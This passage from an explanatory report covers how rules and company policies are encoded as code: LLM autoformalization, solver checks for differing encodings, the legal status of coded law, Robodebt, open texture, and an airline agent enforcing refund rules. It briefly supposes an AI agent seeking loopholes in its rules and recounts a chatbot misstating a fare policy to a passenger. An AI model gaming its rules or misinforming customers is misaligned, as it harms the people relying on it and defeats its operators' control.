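Those percentages should not be applied to an airline's refund rules, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and planning problems are not policies. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. The basis for the syntax figure is also less settled than it looks. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the screening of papers. All three excluded three papers on translation into temporal logic that the survey relies on, even though one of these authors had originally accepted them.

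The results are milder for sentences about computer code. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, collected 541 English statements about what Java programs should do, each with a correct formal version. Without help, Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, translated between 64 and 75 percent of them correctly, depending on the set. The researchers' tool raised those figures to 85 and 91.6 percent.

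The tool asks the model for several translations of the same sentence and looks at where they differ. For example, one sentence states that if an index is valid, the value at that index after an insertion will be the inserted element. In a list of three items, the positions are 0, 1 and 2, but a program may also insert at position 3, which puts the new item at the end. One of the model's translations left out that case by requiring the index to be less than the length of the list. The tool scores each translation partly by translating it back into English and having a model compare the result with the original. If two plausible translations remain, the tool finds a case where they give different answers and asks the programmer which is right. In the experiments, a program that already knew the correct answer stood in for the programmer, so the results don't account for mistakes a real programmer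 might make.

### Asking a solver where two rules differ

A company usually has no correct formal version of its policy to check an encoding against, but it can use an SMT solver to compare two encodings. An SMT solver is a program that takes a formula about numbers and true-or-false values and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

Take the airline's two rules for a booking with a single flight. Rule A blocks a cancellation if the flight has the status "flown". Rule B blocks it if the current time is later than the scheduled departure. Let C stand for any background facts that both encoders accept. The solver then tries to satisfy two formulas:

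1. C and A and not B, which describes a case that A blocks and B allows.
2. C and B and not A, which describes a case that B blocks and A allows.

If neither formula can be true, the rules are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns an example on which they differ. For the first formula, it could return a flight that left five minutes early. For the second, it could return a flight due to leave at 14:00, a current time of 15:00 and a status of "delayed", which is the case from the start of the report in which the aircraft is still at the gate.

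Comparing two rules with a solver is more thorough than running both on a set of test cases, because the solver checks every case the variables can describe. The Catala team's test cases missed the French simulator's error about single-child families overseas. A solver could have found it if both programs had been in a form it could process.

The result depends on C, though. If the encoders include the fact that no flight leaves early, the solver can no longer satisfy the first formula. If they also assume that no flight leaves late, the solver reports that the rules are equivalent and misses the case of the delayed passenger.

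Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looked for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 encode each requirement five times, at a setting that encourages varied answers, and used a solver to compare the five versions in pairs. For 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8 percent), the versions were not all equivalent.

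One cause of the differences was overlapping ranges. Two requirements set thresholds for detecting air in the machine, one for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min", so a rate of exactly 200 falls under both. Some of the model's versions included it in a range and others did not. The solver returned 200 as the value where the versions differed, and the model used it to rewrite the requirement with an explicit boundary. After several rounds, all five versions of every requirement were equivalent.

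The model ended the disagreement by choosing a boundary. The five matching encodings show that the new sentence is clear to the model, but not that the engineers who wrote the requirement would have put the boundary there. Hall and Eiers send the rewritten text to a person for review, so catching a wrong boundary depends on that review.

The method also assumes that the encoders have agreed on their atoms, the step at which the Australian assistants differed widely. Every request to the model contained the same list of 85 variables, because a solver cannot compare a rule about a status field with a rule about a clock unless both use the same vocabulary. The check therefore misses any difference that the vocabulary cannot express. In a separate test, Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements and compared its encoding with the original's. They detected 63 of the faults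 and missed one, a changed value that the list of variables could not express.

Their formal language has a similar limitation. It describes the machine's state at one moment, so it can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". Five encodings could agree perfectly and all omit the requirement that the pump remain stopped.

Five samples from one model are less independent than five people, because they share training and are likely to share misreadings. Using models from different companies, or a person and a model, should help, although the Michigan teams worked separately and still tended to err on the strict side. Some differences come from mistakes in the encoding rather than ambiguity in the text. The Java version that left out the end of the list was a slip, so rewriting the sentence would have been the wrong response. Hall and Eiers acknowledge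 that none of their checks directly measures whether an encoding matches the requirement's intent.

For a company, the check is probably most useful as a source of questions. Judging whether a rule is right is hard, especially for a manager who cannot read code, but a company that knows whom to ask can easily find out whether a customer may cancel at 15:00 when the 14:00 flight is still at the gate. The solver can only find cases on which the encoders differ. If both of the airline's encoders had relied on the status field in the same way, it would have found no difference, and both rules would have refused the passenger who had flown out and wanted to cancel only the return leg.

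## Who decides what the rule means once it is in code?

A solver can show that two rules give different answers for the passenger on the delayed flight, but somebody has to decide which answer is right. When the rule comes from legislation, a judge ultimately decides, and the judge's discretion depends on the code's legal status. A parliament could enact the code, making it the law. A government could publish it as the official reading of a written law, though a court may still reject that reading. Or anyone could publish it as an unofficial aid with no legal force.

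### Code as the law

The best argument for enacting code is that nobody would have to translate the law afterwards. Sadri and her colleagues chose the date on which a foundling becomes a British citizen, and the French family benefits fund seems to have settled a borderline housing case in the applicant's favour. No legislator voted on either choice. If legislators passed the program itself, such choices would be part of the bill, and every agency and software vendor would run the same version. Households could also calculate how a new law would affect them before it took effect.

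Few people want the code itself to be binding. COHUBICOL's *Research Study on Computational Law* puts "digital-first laws" in the third stage of code-driven law, after drafting software and automated policy analysis. Officials who favour encoding usually want drafters and programmers to work together, which does not settle whether the code binds anyone. Digital.govt.nz's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* argues that developing policy, text and digital rules together avoids a mismatch between what a government intends and what its computers do.

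Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes rejected the stronger idea in their 2021 study *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, arguing that enacting code would undermine the separation of powers and the role of the judiciary, and would give the executive too much power. The New Zealand Law Foundation, which funded the study, summarises it in *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021).

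If the code is the law, a judge has little left to decide except whether somebody entered the facts correctly. For example, the first version of the Imperial College rule on abandoned infants denied citizenship to a baby whose parents nobody could identify. If Parliament had enacted that version, the baby's lawyer could not have relied on the words "unless the contrary is shown", because the law would not have contained them.

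Courts sometimes correct obvious errors in ordinary statutes and might do the same for enacted code. But they would first have to work out from the code alone what Parliament had meant, and few judges or members of parliament could read it. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* raises the related worry that code written while a law is being drafted may be too rigid to treat unforeseen cases fairly.

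### Code as the official reading

A government can avoid most of these problems by keeping the written text as the law and publishing one encoding as its own interpretation. Barraclough and his co-authors expect law as code to spread, and they consider computational models of statutes useful for public services and access to justice, provided the code stays subordinate to written law.

Regulators already publish their interpretations in prose. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), for example, issues guides that explain how it reads the laws it enforces. An official encoding would do the same job more precisely. Companies would not each have to make their own translation, which is why Wong wanted one authoritative engine, and one public body would be answerable for mistakes. Legislatures would still pass laws as text, courts would still have the final say, and a person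 who lost under the official reading could challenge it.

Most people never go to court, so for them the official reading settles the matter. The New Zealand researchers found that some statutes already let agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems". They want Parliament to give more guidance on how to judge whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including whether it applies a legally reliable interpretation. They also criticized a bill for a compulsory national internet filter because it left agencies to decide how the filter would work before anyone had written the rules for review and appeal.

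An official encoder also has to choose a method of reading. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between advocates who favour a plain reading of the text and scholars who think encoding requires more interpretation. Australian courts have preferred to read provisions in context since a landmark case in 1998, so an encoder who looks only at the words of a clause is using a method the courts no longer favour. Burdon and colleagues accept that a plain reading is sometimes appropriate, but only if the encoder has considered the alternatives, and they think many encoders have simply defaulted to it.

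Burdon and colleagues cite an analysis of a two-sentence provision that Layman Allen had studied with a colleague, in which sentence structure alone produced 48 possible interpretations. A government that publishes an official encoding of such a provision chooses one of many readings, and a court might prefer another.

### Code as an unofficial aid

Most encodings today have no legal force. The argument for keeping them that way is that mistakes do less damage and outsiders can find them. The Catala team discovered the missing article on overseas families by building its own version of the family benefits rules and comparing it with the French simulator. It didn't need permission or a court ruling to do that. The legislature and the courts carry on as before, and anyone who disagrees with an encoding can ignore it.

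People can only ignore a wrong answer if they know it is wrong. The Conversation article gives the example of a tool that wrongly tells someone they are ineligible for a welfare payment, and raises the questions of how anyone would identify the mistake and who would be liable. The person will probably not apply. The agency then has no claim to refuse, so there is no decision to appeal and the error may never be discovered.

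A program's legal status is also a poor guide to how much power it has. An agency can describe its program as just an administrative tool and still act on every result before a person reviews it. The Australian cases below show what an encoder can unintentionally change and what can happen when an agency acts on a wrong reading.

### Encoding a code of conduct for banks

Huggins, Witt and Burdon (2023), in *Digital distortions and interpretive choices*, encoded the ePayments Code, an Australian code of conduct for consumer electronic payments, including cash withdrawals, card payments and online banking. They picked it because it was fairly self-contained, dealt with transactions and used plain English, and they expected it to be easier to encode than a complex statute. But they found that ambiguous and discretionary provisions made it hard to turn into if-then rules.

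They call the resulting disconnects between rule and code "digital distortions" and explain them by comparing an encoding to a map, an idea they take from the sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos. A map has to leave things out to be useful, and the mapmaker decides what. They identify four kinds of choice:

- Scale is the choice of which documents to encode. The current version, ASIC's *ePayments Code* (2022), has one clause on passcode security requirements and another on passcode security guidelines. An encoder must decide whether the guidelines belong in the program at all.
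- Projection is the conversion of ordinary language into strict if-then logic. If a provision leaves something to a bank's discretion, the encoder has to replace the discretion with a condition or hand the question back to a person.
- Symbolisation is the choice of programming language. Huggins and her co-authors used Turnip, the language of the copyright experiment, and report that this choice shaped which features of the Code came to the fore.
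- Orientation is the choice of whom the program is for. They wrote theirs to inform consumers, and it would need changes before anybody used it for another purpose.

Suppose a thief empties an account with a stolen card, and the rule says the bank must bear the loss unless it can prove that the customer was careless. Two different programs could both be fair encodings of that rule. A program for customers might ask whether they wrote down their passcode, while a program for the bank would ask what evidence it has. A customer who tells the first program that she wrote down her passcode may conclude that she has lost her money, although the bank cannot prove it and would have to pay.

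Huggins and colleagues conclude that an encoding is one simplified version of a rule and that different users may need different versions. This conflicts with Wong's wish for a single authoritative engine. If a bank and its customer each have a version, someone has to choose between them when they disagree. Huggins and colleagues' study describes their own encoding and what shaped it, so it is good evidence that encoding a rule involves choices, but it does not measure how often those choices would change who pays.

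The legal status of the source text also matters. The ePayments Code is voluntary, and the principles that Australian courts use to interpret statutes do not apply in the same way to rules that Parliament did not make. The researchers argue that encoders are more likely to distort a rule without those principles to guide them. The government has said it intends to make a code of this kind mandatory. If it did, encoders would have to follow stricter principles of interpretation, and some of their earlier choices might become wrong even where the wording stayed the same.

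A company's usage policy has even less legal backing than the ePayments Code. Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024), a guide for the public, explains that almost all Australian banks follow the Code and that external dispute resolution schemes take it into account. A customer who thinks a bank has misread the Code can therefore take the question to one of these schemes.

### What went wrong in Robodebt

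Robodebt is the popular name for a system that Services Australia, Australia's welfare agency, used to find people it believed it had overpaid and demand the money back. It compared what people had told the agency with their tax records. Huggins, Witt and Burdon (2024), in *Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation*, trace its failure to a flawed interpretation of two sections of the Social Security Act 1991, which set out what the government must establish before it can raise a debt. Courts had already required strong evidence for this, but the program relied on averages.

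Average income is weak evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing while on benefits. The tax office records $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The program applies that average to every fortnight for which she claimed benefits and calculates that she owes money.

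The arithmetic is correct, and Huggins and her co-authors describe no programming error, such as dividing by 25 instead of 26. The legal error was to treat an average as proof of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. A tester who checked the program against its specification would have passed it. Two people who independently encoded the same specification would probably have written equivalent rules, so a solver would have found no difference between the two sets of rules.

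The error also put the burden of proof on the wrong side, much as the first rule for abandoned infants did. The government was supposed to show that a debt existed, but when recipients did not produce payslips, sometimes for jobs they had left years before, the agency could rely on the average.

An official who made this mistake by hand would have harmed only the people whose cases they handled. Through the program, the government raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, and it settled a class action at a cost of more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

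The program also ran for years before anyone stopped it. From 2017, members of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions rejected averaged debts in individual cases. Each ruling cancelled or reduced one person's debt, but the agency did not appeal, so no higher body ruled on the question and the program kept producing debts. In late 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a Federal Court judge noted that a debt presumed from averaged income was not based on "probative material".

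Huggins and colleagues recommend that encoders document their interpretive choices so that outsiders can review them. That would help in many cases, but it would not have been enough here, because critics already knew in 2017 that the agency was averaging income. The recipients who complained had no way to turn a successful appeal into a change to the program.

### Rule statements that everyone can read

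GovCMS, a website platform shared by Australian government agencies, tried a more cautious approach. In a 12-month trial, its staff worked with 12 agencies on 14 projects, such as eligibility checkers and benefit calculators. According to GovCMS's *Introducing Rules as Code*, the encoded rules exist alongside the original law rather than replacing it. The programme recommends encoding rules with firm requirements, where the answer is a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number.

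As an example, it cites a New South Wales service that tells organisers whether they need permission for a raffle or similar activity. The organiser fills in a web form and gets an immediate answer based on the state's Community Gaming Act and its regulation.

GovCMS's *Turning policy in to logic*, published when the 18-month experimental phase ended in late 2025, reports that writing the rules as code often exposed gaps and ambiguities in the policies. The teams therefore wrote "rules statements" in plain English before coding and used them to get everyone involved to agree on what the rules were. Technical and policy staff resolved their differences best by talking them through in meetings. The finished tools displayed the same statements on the results page so that users could see how the program had reached its answer.

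These statements help a user contest a decision because they let the user compare the encoder's reading with the law. If a raffle organiser reads "You need a permit because the prize is worth more than the limit", she can check the limit in the regulation. If she sees only "Permit required", she has to trust the program.

The approach adds a third text, so if someone edits the code but not the statement, the results page will display a reason the program did not use. GovCMS sells this service to agencies and publishes no figures on how often its tools were right or whether users challenged their answers.

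### Which version prevails for an AI agent?

A company that deploys an AI agent usually writes the policy, interprets it and enforces it. It can therefore settle an unclear rule in an afternoon, whereas Services Australia's reading of the legislation stood for years. But no outsider has to agree with the company's answer or even know about it.

The company also has several versions of the same rule. Suppose the airline's published terms allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The person who wrote the agent's prompt shortened this to "customers can cancel free of charge on the day they book". The policy engine blocks free cancellation more than 24 hours after the booking system created the record, which happens when a customer first puts seats on hold.

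Two passengers then ask the agent to cancel:

1. Maria booked at 22:00 on Monday and asks at 10:00 on Tuesday. Under the published terms she can cancel free of charge. The agent follows its prompt and tells her that she can't. The engine would have allowed the cancellation, but the agent never requests it.
2. Tom held his seats at 09:00 on Sunday, booked at 08:00 on Monday and asks at noon on Monday. The published terms and the prompt both allow it, so the agent tells him yes. The engine counts 27 hours and blocks the cancellation.

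A passenger gets the free cancellation only if the prompt and the compiled rule both allow it. The published terms, which the legal department would regard as the real policy, don't directly affect either decision to refuse. If the prompt and the rule are both too generous, the airline loses money, and it may take longer to notice because passengers don't complain about getting refunds.

The airline can interpret its internal instructions as it likes, but its published terms are part of its contract with Maria and Tom, and a court could reject the airline's interpretation of them. What the agent tells a customer may also bind the airline. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal decision, a chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling, although a page on the airline's website said otherwise. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible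 for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable despite its official written policy.

A company can reduce the confusion by deciding in advance which text takes precedence, as contracts made up of several documents often do. If the published terms rank above the prompt and the compiled rule, an engineer who finds a difference knows to correct whichever differs from the terms. But the ranking only helps once somebody notices the difference, and that person will often be a customer.

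The customer then needs someone to complain to. If Tom complains to the agent, it can only repeat the refusal, and a customer-service manager may be unable to read the rule. Parts of a solution already exist in the source tags on Mondl and colleagues' medical rules and in the explanations that Hong and colleagues' checks return with a refusal. If the airline showed Tom an explanation in the style of the Australian rules statements, he could reply that he had booked only that morning.

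The manager should then be able to correct the rule as well as Tom's booking. Like the welfare tribunal in 2017, a supervisor who only overrides the refusal fixes one case, and the engine will still refuse the next passenger who puts seats on hold.

### Making the formal text the contract

One way to avoid conflicts between versions of a rule is to have only one version. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) proposes this for AI agents. Usually, lawyers write a contract, people interpret it, developers implement it approximately, and the AI system's behavior follows from that implementation. Ambiguity can enter at each step. Under the proposal, the formal rules are both the legal document and the constraint on the agent, so no developer has to translate one into the other.

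Wiles demonstrates the idea with Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog sold under a three-sentence contract. Fluffy must stop a person who gets within 100 metres of the home at night, or its manufacturer receives a poor rating. Fluffy must stay within 200 metres of the home. Fluffy may use its taser. Each sentence becomes a rule in Wolfram Language, a programming language that handles symbols as well as numbers. If a person is 80 metres away at night, the rules return obligations to stop the person and stay within bounds, and a permission to use the taser.

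Each result is a short expression that an auditor can read as a record of the rules that applied when Fluffy acted. Wiles also prefers to treat anything not explicitly permitted as unauthorised, as AWS's engine does by default, because this is safer with an AI system that might look for loopholes.

Wiles acknowledges that gaps remain where somebody turns an intention into formal rules and where the robot turns the rules' conclusions into action. "Stop a person" could mean warning, blocking or tackling. But the printed code also differs from the three English sentences in ways the paper doesn't discuss. The English permits the taser without conditions, whereas the code permits it only when an unnamed condition is true, and the person running the example supplies the value. The code also omits the poor rating for the manufacturer, so if the code is the contract, the customer has lost that penalty.

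Translating rules into code can also introduce errors. Wiles asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English rules and later found that three of the translations ran without error messages but were wrong. Under one of the rules, if a manager must do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the agenda. The translated code never checks whether the person is a manager, so it gives the secretary of Dave, who is not a manager, a duty that the English rule does not impose. The model did not flag the mistake, and Wiles missed it at the time. Wiles expects newer models to do better, but in a contract that exists only as code, a mistake like this becomes one of the terms. If the contract also had an English version, the secretary could at least point out the difference.

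The single text therefore suits parties who can read it and who care more about certainty than about unforeseen cases, such as two companies whose agents trade standard products. It suits an airline passenger much less. Wiles does not propose it for all law, and leaves out words such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which are often deliberately vague.

### Pairing a coded clause with an ordinary one

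Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that rules written only by the company that deploys an agent can limit which resources the agent reaches, but do not settle the legal authority under which it acts. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to log in, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it the power to act.

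One proposed architecture registers each AI system with an independent registry and ties it to one or more identified people or companies. Legal instruments attached to the system govern what it does, and software evaluates them each time the system acts. These instruments pair a coded clause with a natural-language clause, which a court can read as it would any other contract term.

The airline's cancellation rule shows how this differs from a single formal text. Suppose the coded clause blocks cancellation after the scheduled departure time, and the paired sentence rules out cancelling "a flight already flown". With or without the sentence, the engine refuses a passenger whose 14:00 flight is still at the gate at 15:00. With the sentence, she can argue to a tribunal that the flight had not flown, and she should win. If the code were the only text, she would have agreed to the time in the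 code and would have to persuade the tribunal to set it aside. She could also look in the registry to find out whom to claim against.

The pairing leaves interpretation to the courts but creates two texts that can disagree. The engine acts immediately, months before the court rules. A late refund may be enough for a cancelled flight, but no ruling can recover medical records that an agent has deleted or recall a message it has sent. Blycha and her co-authors list consistency after the act among the limits of their architecture, along with drafting and remaining liability under ordinary law.

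An instrument may also carry a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. A person or a program must interpret those texts within moments. The architecture allows for semantic evaluation, which works on meaning, as well as clauses with fixed outcomes. If a language model does this evaluation, the company is again relying on a model's reading of a written text, which a policy engine was supposed to avoid. Blycha and colleagues leave empirical validation open, so there is no evidence yet on how often the two halves of a pair would disagree.

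## What can a formal rule do with a term the law leaves open?

An airline that has decided who has the last word on its refund policy may still not know how to encode "in exceptional circumstances", because nobody can list the circumstances beforehand. Legal encoders have faced this problem at least since the British Nationality Act, which requires "good character", and they have several ways of handling it, each with a drawback.

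### No vehicles in the park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained in 1945 why better definitions do not eliminate such terms. Suppose a neighbour's cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had certainly died. People would not know whether to still call it a cat, because nobody has had a reason to make a rule for such a creature. Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague, but anyone who needs a sharper word can fix a number of grains. "Gold" is not vague in practice, since chemists can test for it. Even so, a substance might one day pass every known test and also give off a new kind of radiation. A new definition could settle whether that substance is gold, but it could not settle every later surprise.

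H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. His example, first published in 1958, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly bars a car, but people can reasonably dispute whether it bars a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the settled meaning of a legal term its core and the disputable cases its penumbra. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he gave two reasons why drafters cannot remove the penumbra. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they also have not decided what they want in the cases they miss. A council that bans vehicles is thinking of peace and quiet. It has not weighed peace and quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, so whoever applies the rule to the child has to make that choice.

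Lon Fuller, an American legal scholar, replied that a rule can give doubtful results even in a term's core cases. If veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. This example is more worrying for an encoder, because the atom "is a vehicle" has a clear value and the rule still gives a questionable answer.

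Terms that look closed can also become open later. Texas lets drivers use certain highway lanes only if the car carries at least two people, a rule that seems to require only counting. The rule had not changed, but in 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant contested her ticket by arguing that her unborn child was the second person.

In Hart's theory, courts resolve disputes over open terms. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which proposes the theory as a model for specifying how AI should behave, explains that each decision on a disputed case becomes a precedent for the next dispute on the same issue. The penumbra never disappears, but judges settle parts of it over time. An encoding of the text alone doesn't include this process.

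### Other kinds of unclear language

Several other problems look like open texture but have different remedies.

An ambiguous sentence has two or more definite readings, and the encoder has to find out which one the author meant. The report of New Zealand's Better Rules project contains an unintended example, a simplified subsidy formula written without brackets: "income - base-rate / number of dependants x 10% x payment made". Following the usual order of arithmetic, a reader would divide the base rate by the number of dependants, multiply the result by the other two figures, and subtract that from income. The project's Python code instead subtracts the base rate from income and divides the result by the other three figures. The team had reported that writing text and code side by side eliminated translation errors. The formula was only an illustration, and adding brackets would remove the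 ambiguity.

A vague term has no exact boundary on a scale. A policy that bars calls to customers "late at night" becomes exact once somebody picks 21:00 as the cutoff. The result for a call at 21:01 is then arbitrary, but most people accept that.

Discretion is a different case, because the law may be clear about who chooses. Under the Nationality Act, the Secretary of State may, "if he thinks fit", grant naturalisation to an applicant who meets the requirements. An encoder needs to know what the Secretary of State decided, but does not need to work out what "thinks fit" means.

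With some words, people disagree about the standard itself. *Metis AI* (2026), which sorts tasks by the demands they make, discusses Hart's open texture alongside what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as justice, democracy and fairness. People dispute the correct use of these concepts permanently and legitimately. An airline that promises "fair" treatment is using one of them. But a term can have open texture without any dispute. In one of the paper's examples, a person working alone has to judge whether a project has made "reasonable progress" under a grant whose vague terms do not supply the answer.

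Legislatures often use open terms such as "reasonable" on purpose, as Layman Allen accepted in 1957. An encoder who replaces that word with a number is therefore making a decision that the drafter meant to leave to somebody else.

### What encoders do with "good character"

The simplest approach is to make the vague term a condition of the answer, as the British Nationality Act program did when it concluded that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Sergot and colleagues could do this because the Act's vague phrases, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", occur only at the lowest level of detail. Questions higher up depend mainly on concrete matters such as where and when somebody was born. The program could therefore do nearly all its work first and leave the vague condition to the end.

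The qualified answer is accurate, but it leaves open the question that a person with an old conviction most wanted answered. It also depends on somebody reading it. A policy engine has to allow or block a refund, so it cannot allow one "if the circumstances are exceptional". If its encoder sets it to assume that the circumstances are exceptional, every customer gets the refund.

The program can instead ask the user. The eligibility code in the Better Rules report comes close to this, taking "usual place of residence" as a true or false value that somebody else has to supply. A woman who works in another city four nights a week then has to decide what the statute means by her usual residence. She may not know that she is interpreting a statute, and she has a reason to prefer one answer. Diver adds that the designers shape people's answers through their assumptions about which questions to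 ask and how to ask them.

Encoders can also make an official's decision the input. This is often the most faithful choice, because many statutes already work that way. For Peter to be naturalised, the law requires the Secretary of State to be satisfied that he is of good character, rather than requiring good character itself. An atom recording that the minister was satisfied, and when, matches the law exactly. The program can then check that the minister made the decision and that Peter met the other conditions, but not whether the decision was a good one.

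The device also assumes that the official actually makes the decision. In *Code-Driven Law*, a chapter on what happens to law when code applies it, Hildebrandt (2020) asks when a decision signed by a person should still count as automated. Her examples are an official who does not understand the software's recommendation and one who has no power to depart from it.

A more ambitious approach is to add rules of thumb. Sergot and colleagues considered rules, drawn from earlier cases, that reduce a vague concept to concrete ones without covering every case. For example, one rule might be that a person with no criminal conviction in the past ten years is of good character, which would deal quickly with most applicants. They left such rules out of the program, though others in their group were working on them.

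Under negation as failure, a program that cannot prove a person has good character concludes that they lack it, so a rule of thumb meant to recognise easy cases silently rejects the hard ones. It would reject, for example, a man whose only conviction was for joining a peaceful protest under a dictatorship. The encoder can avoid this by sending everyone who doesn't meet the rule of thumb to an official, but must then make sure that officials have time to review these cases.

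The easiest option is to leave the provision out. Fariba Sadri omitted some of the minister's discretionary decisions, which did no harm because the program was an experiment. In a working system, the effect of an omission depends on the default. Mondl and colleagues' medical rules permit whatever no rule forbids, so an omitted prohibition becomes a permission. If a system instead forbids whatever no rule permits, an airline that leaves out its "exceptional circumstances" waiver in effect abolishes it.

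### Checking the reasoning and not the answer

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI with formally verified law, accepts that much legal analysis is open-textured, including constitutional balancing and tests of reasonableness. It argues that a machine can still verify some qualities of such analysis. For example, a court that balances constitutional rights has to discuss all the rights affected, and a program could check that an argument covers every required factor, in the right order, with valid steps between them.

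This would fit the five matters that the Australian Copyright Act lists for research copying. A program cannot determine whether the copying was fair, but it can reject an assessment that mentions only four of them. The airline could likewise require its agent to record the cause of the problem, the customer's loss and any earlier waivers before it asks for an exceptional refund. This would catch careless decisions but not bad ones that address every heading, and a language model can easily produce text for each one.

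*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for building and testing formal theories of law and ethics, and says that the method "does not eliminate the open-texture challenge". In related work, researchers had used a computer to verify the philosopher E. J. Lowe's argument for the existence of God. They had to interpret terms such as "necessary being" and "concrete being" in context, over several rounds, before they had a formal version the computer could verify. The proof holds for the meanings they chose, so a critic of Lowe could accept it and still reject those meanings.

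### Which provisions suit encoding?

The Better Rules team had three weeks in 2018, so it could only explore this question. Its report, published by Digital.govt.nz, concludes that not all legislation is suitable and identifies five features that make a provision worth encoding:

- It involves a calculation.
- It needs factual information to determine whether somebody is eligible, entitled or covered.
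- It sets out a process that people use repeatedly.
- It sets out a compliance process or obligation, such as 14 steps that must take place before raw milk can be certified as fit to drink.
- It sets out a process or system that a government can deliver digitally.

The list covers whether a provision is worth encoding as well as whether it can be encoded. A provision that sets up a new public body is probably easy to encode, but it takes effect only once, so the code would be useless. The team drew the list from its own discussions and two short experiments, and did not test it by encoding provisions with and without the listed features.

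The report also advises drafters to distinguish factual conditions, such as age, from legal conditions, such as reasonableness, which cause problems for proof and certainty. Conditions without a yes-or-no answer should go as low in the decision model as possible, so that they do not make the conditions after them uncertain too. The British Nationality Act was already structured this way, which is partly why the Prolog version worked.

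Suppose the airline waives a fee if the customer booked directly, asks before departure and has exceptional circumstances. If the engine tests the circumstances first, staff have to assess every request, whereas if it tests them last, staff see only the customers who pass the two factual tests. The order doesn't change who should get the waiver, but it greatly affects how often staff have to exercise judgement.

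The team's own hardest word was "week", which was not on anyone's list of vague terms. It looks like a factual condition, and in most cases it is one. New Zealand's Holidays Act guarantees employees four weeks of paid leave a year, on the assumption that a week means Monday to Friday and 40 hours. When an employee works irregular shifts, it is hard for the employer and the payroll software to determine how much leave is owed and how much of it an absence uses up.

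Diver objects that the project kept the problem manageable by covering only one part of the Holidays Act, while the meaning of a provision also depends on court decisions, constitutional law and general principles. He points out that any rule can be formalised, so calling a rule "suitable for encoding" expresses a choice about consequences rather than a fact about the text. He asks who gets to make that choice. In a company it will often be the engineer, who may not notice that defining "week" or "customer" involves a choice.

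### Can people spot the open terms?

An encoder who wants to leave open-textured terms to a person has to find them first. Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of open-texture in law*, tested whether readers agree on which words in a legal text are open-textured. They asked 26 participants to mark those words and compared the markings between pairs of participants.

Their measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two people would reach by chance:

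κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Guitton and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.7, which they regard as high. Two readers would score 0.7 if they made the same choice for 85 percent of words and would have matched on 50 percent by guessing (0.35 ÷ 0.5). When readers agreed that a word was open, they also largely agreed on how open it was. Four readers flagged nearly the same clauses as a group of 24, so a company could do this with its own policy using only a few readers. *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, a 2025 follow-up by Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, proposes using language models to flag the open terms.

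The result is encouraging but narrower than it sounds. Two people can agree that "reasonable" is open and still disagree about every case it applies to. The experiment also tested only part of the researchers' theory, which compares a legal term to a lever under several forces: the wording, the resources someone brings to challenge a definition, and the merit of the challenge. Readers can judge the wording in advance, but they cannot foresee that a pregnant driver will one day contest the meaning of a second person in the car. A company's policy engine may attract more challenges than most statutes, because a customer can try a new argument on the agent for free.

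### Does code settle the meaning too early?

Hildebrandt makes the best-known argument that this problem is built into code. A machine can only apply a rule that somebody has formalised, and formalising a rule requires removing its ambiguity, which is an act of interpretation. The encoder therefore interprets the rule before any case has arisen and, when the code executes itself, in effect applies it too. She says that code-driven law folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke", although constitutions give them to different institutions so that each can check the others.

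Hildebrandt argues that open texture helps the law protect people. Because a term such as "good faith" or "reasonableness" allows more than one reading, a person subject to it can contest the official reading, and a court then has to give reasons for choosing between them. Open texture also lets the law adapt. A contract may seem clear until an unexpected event makes its literal terms unreasonable, and judges can then adjust what each side may expect of the other. Code, in her phrase, freezes the future and scales the past, because it repeats earlier decisions in circumstances its authors did not imagine.

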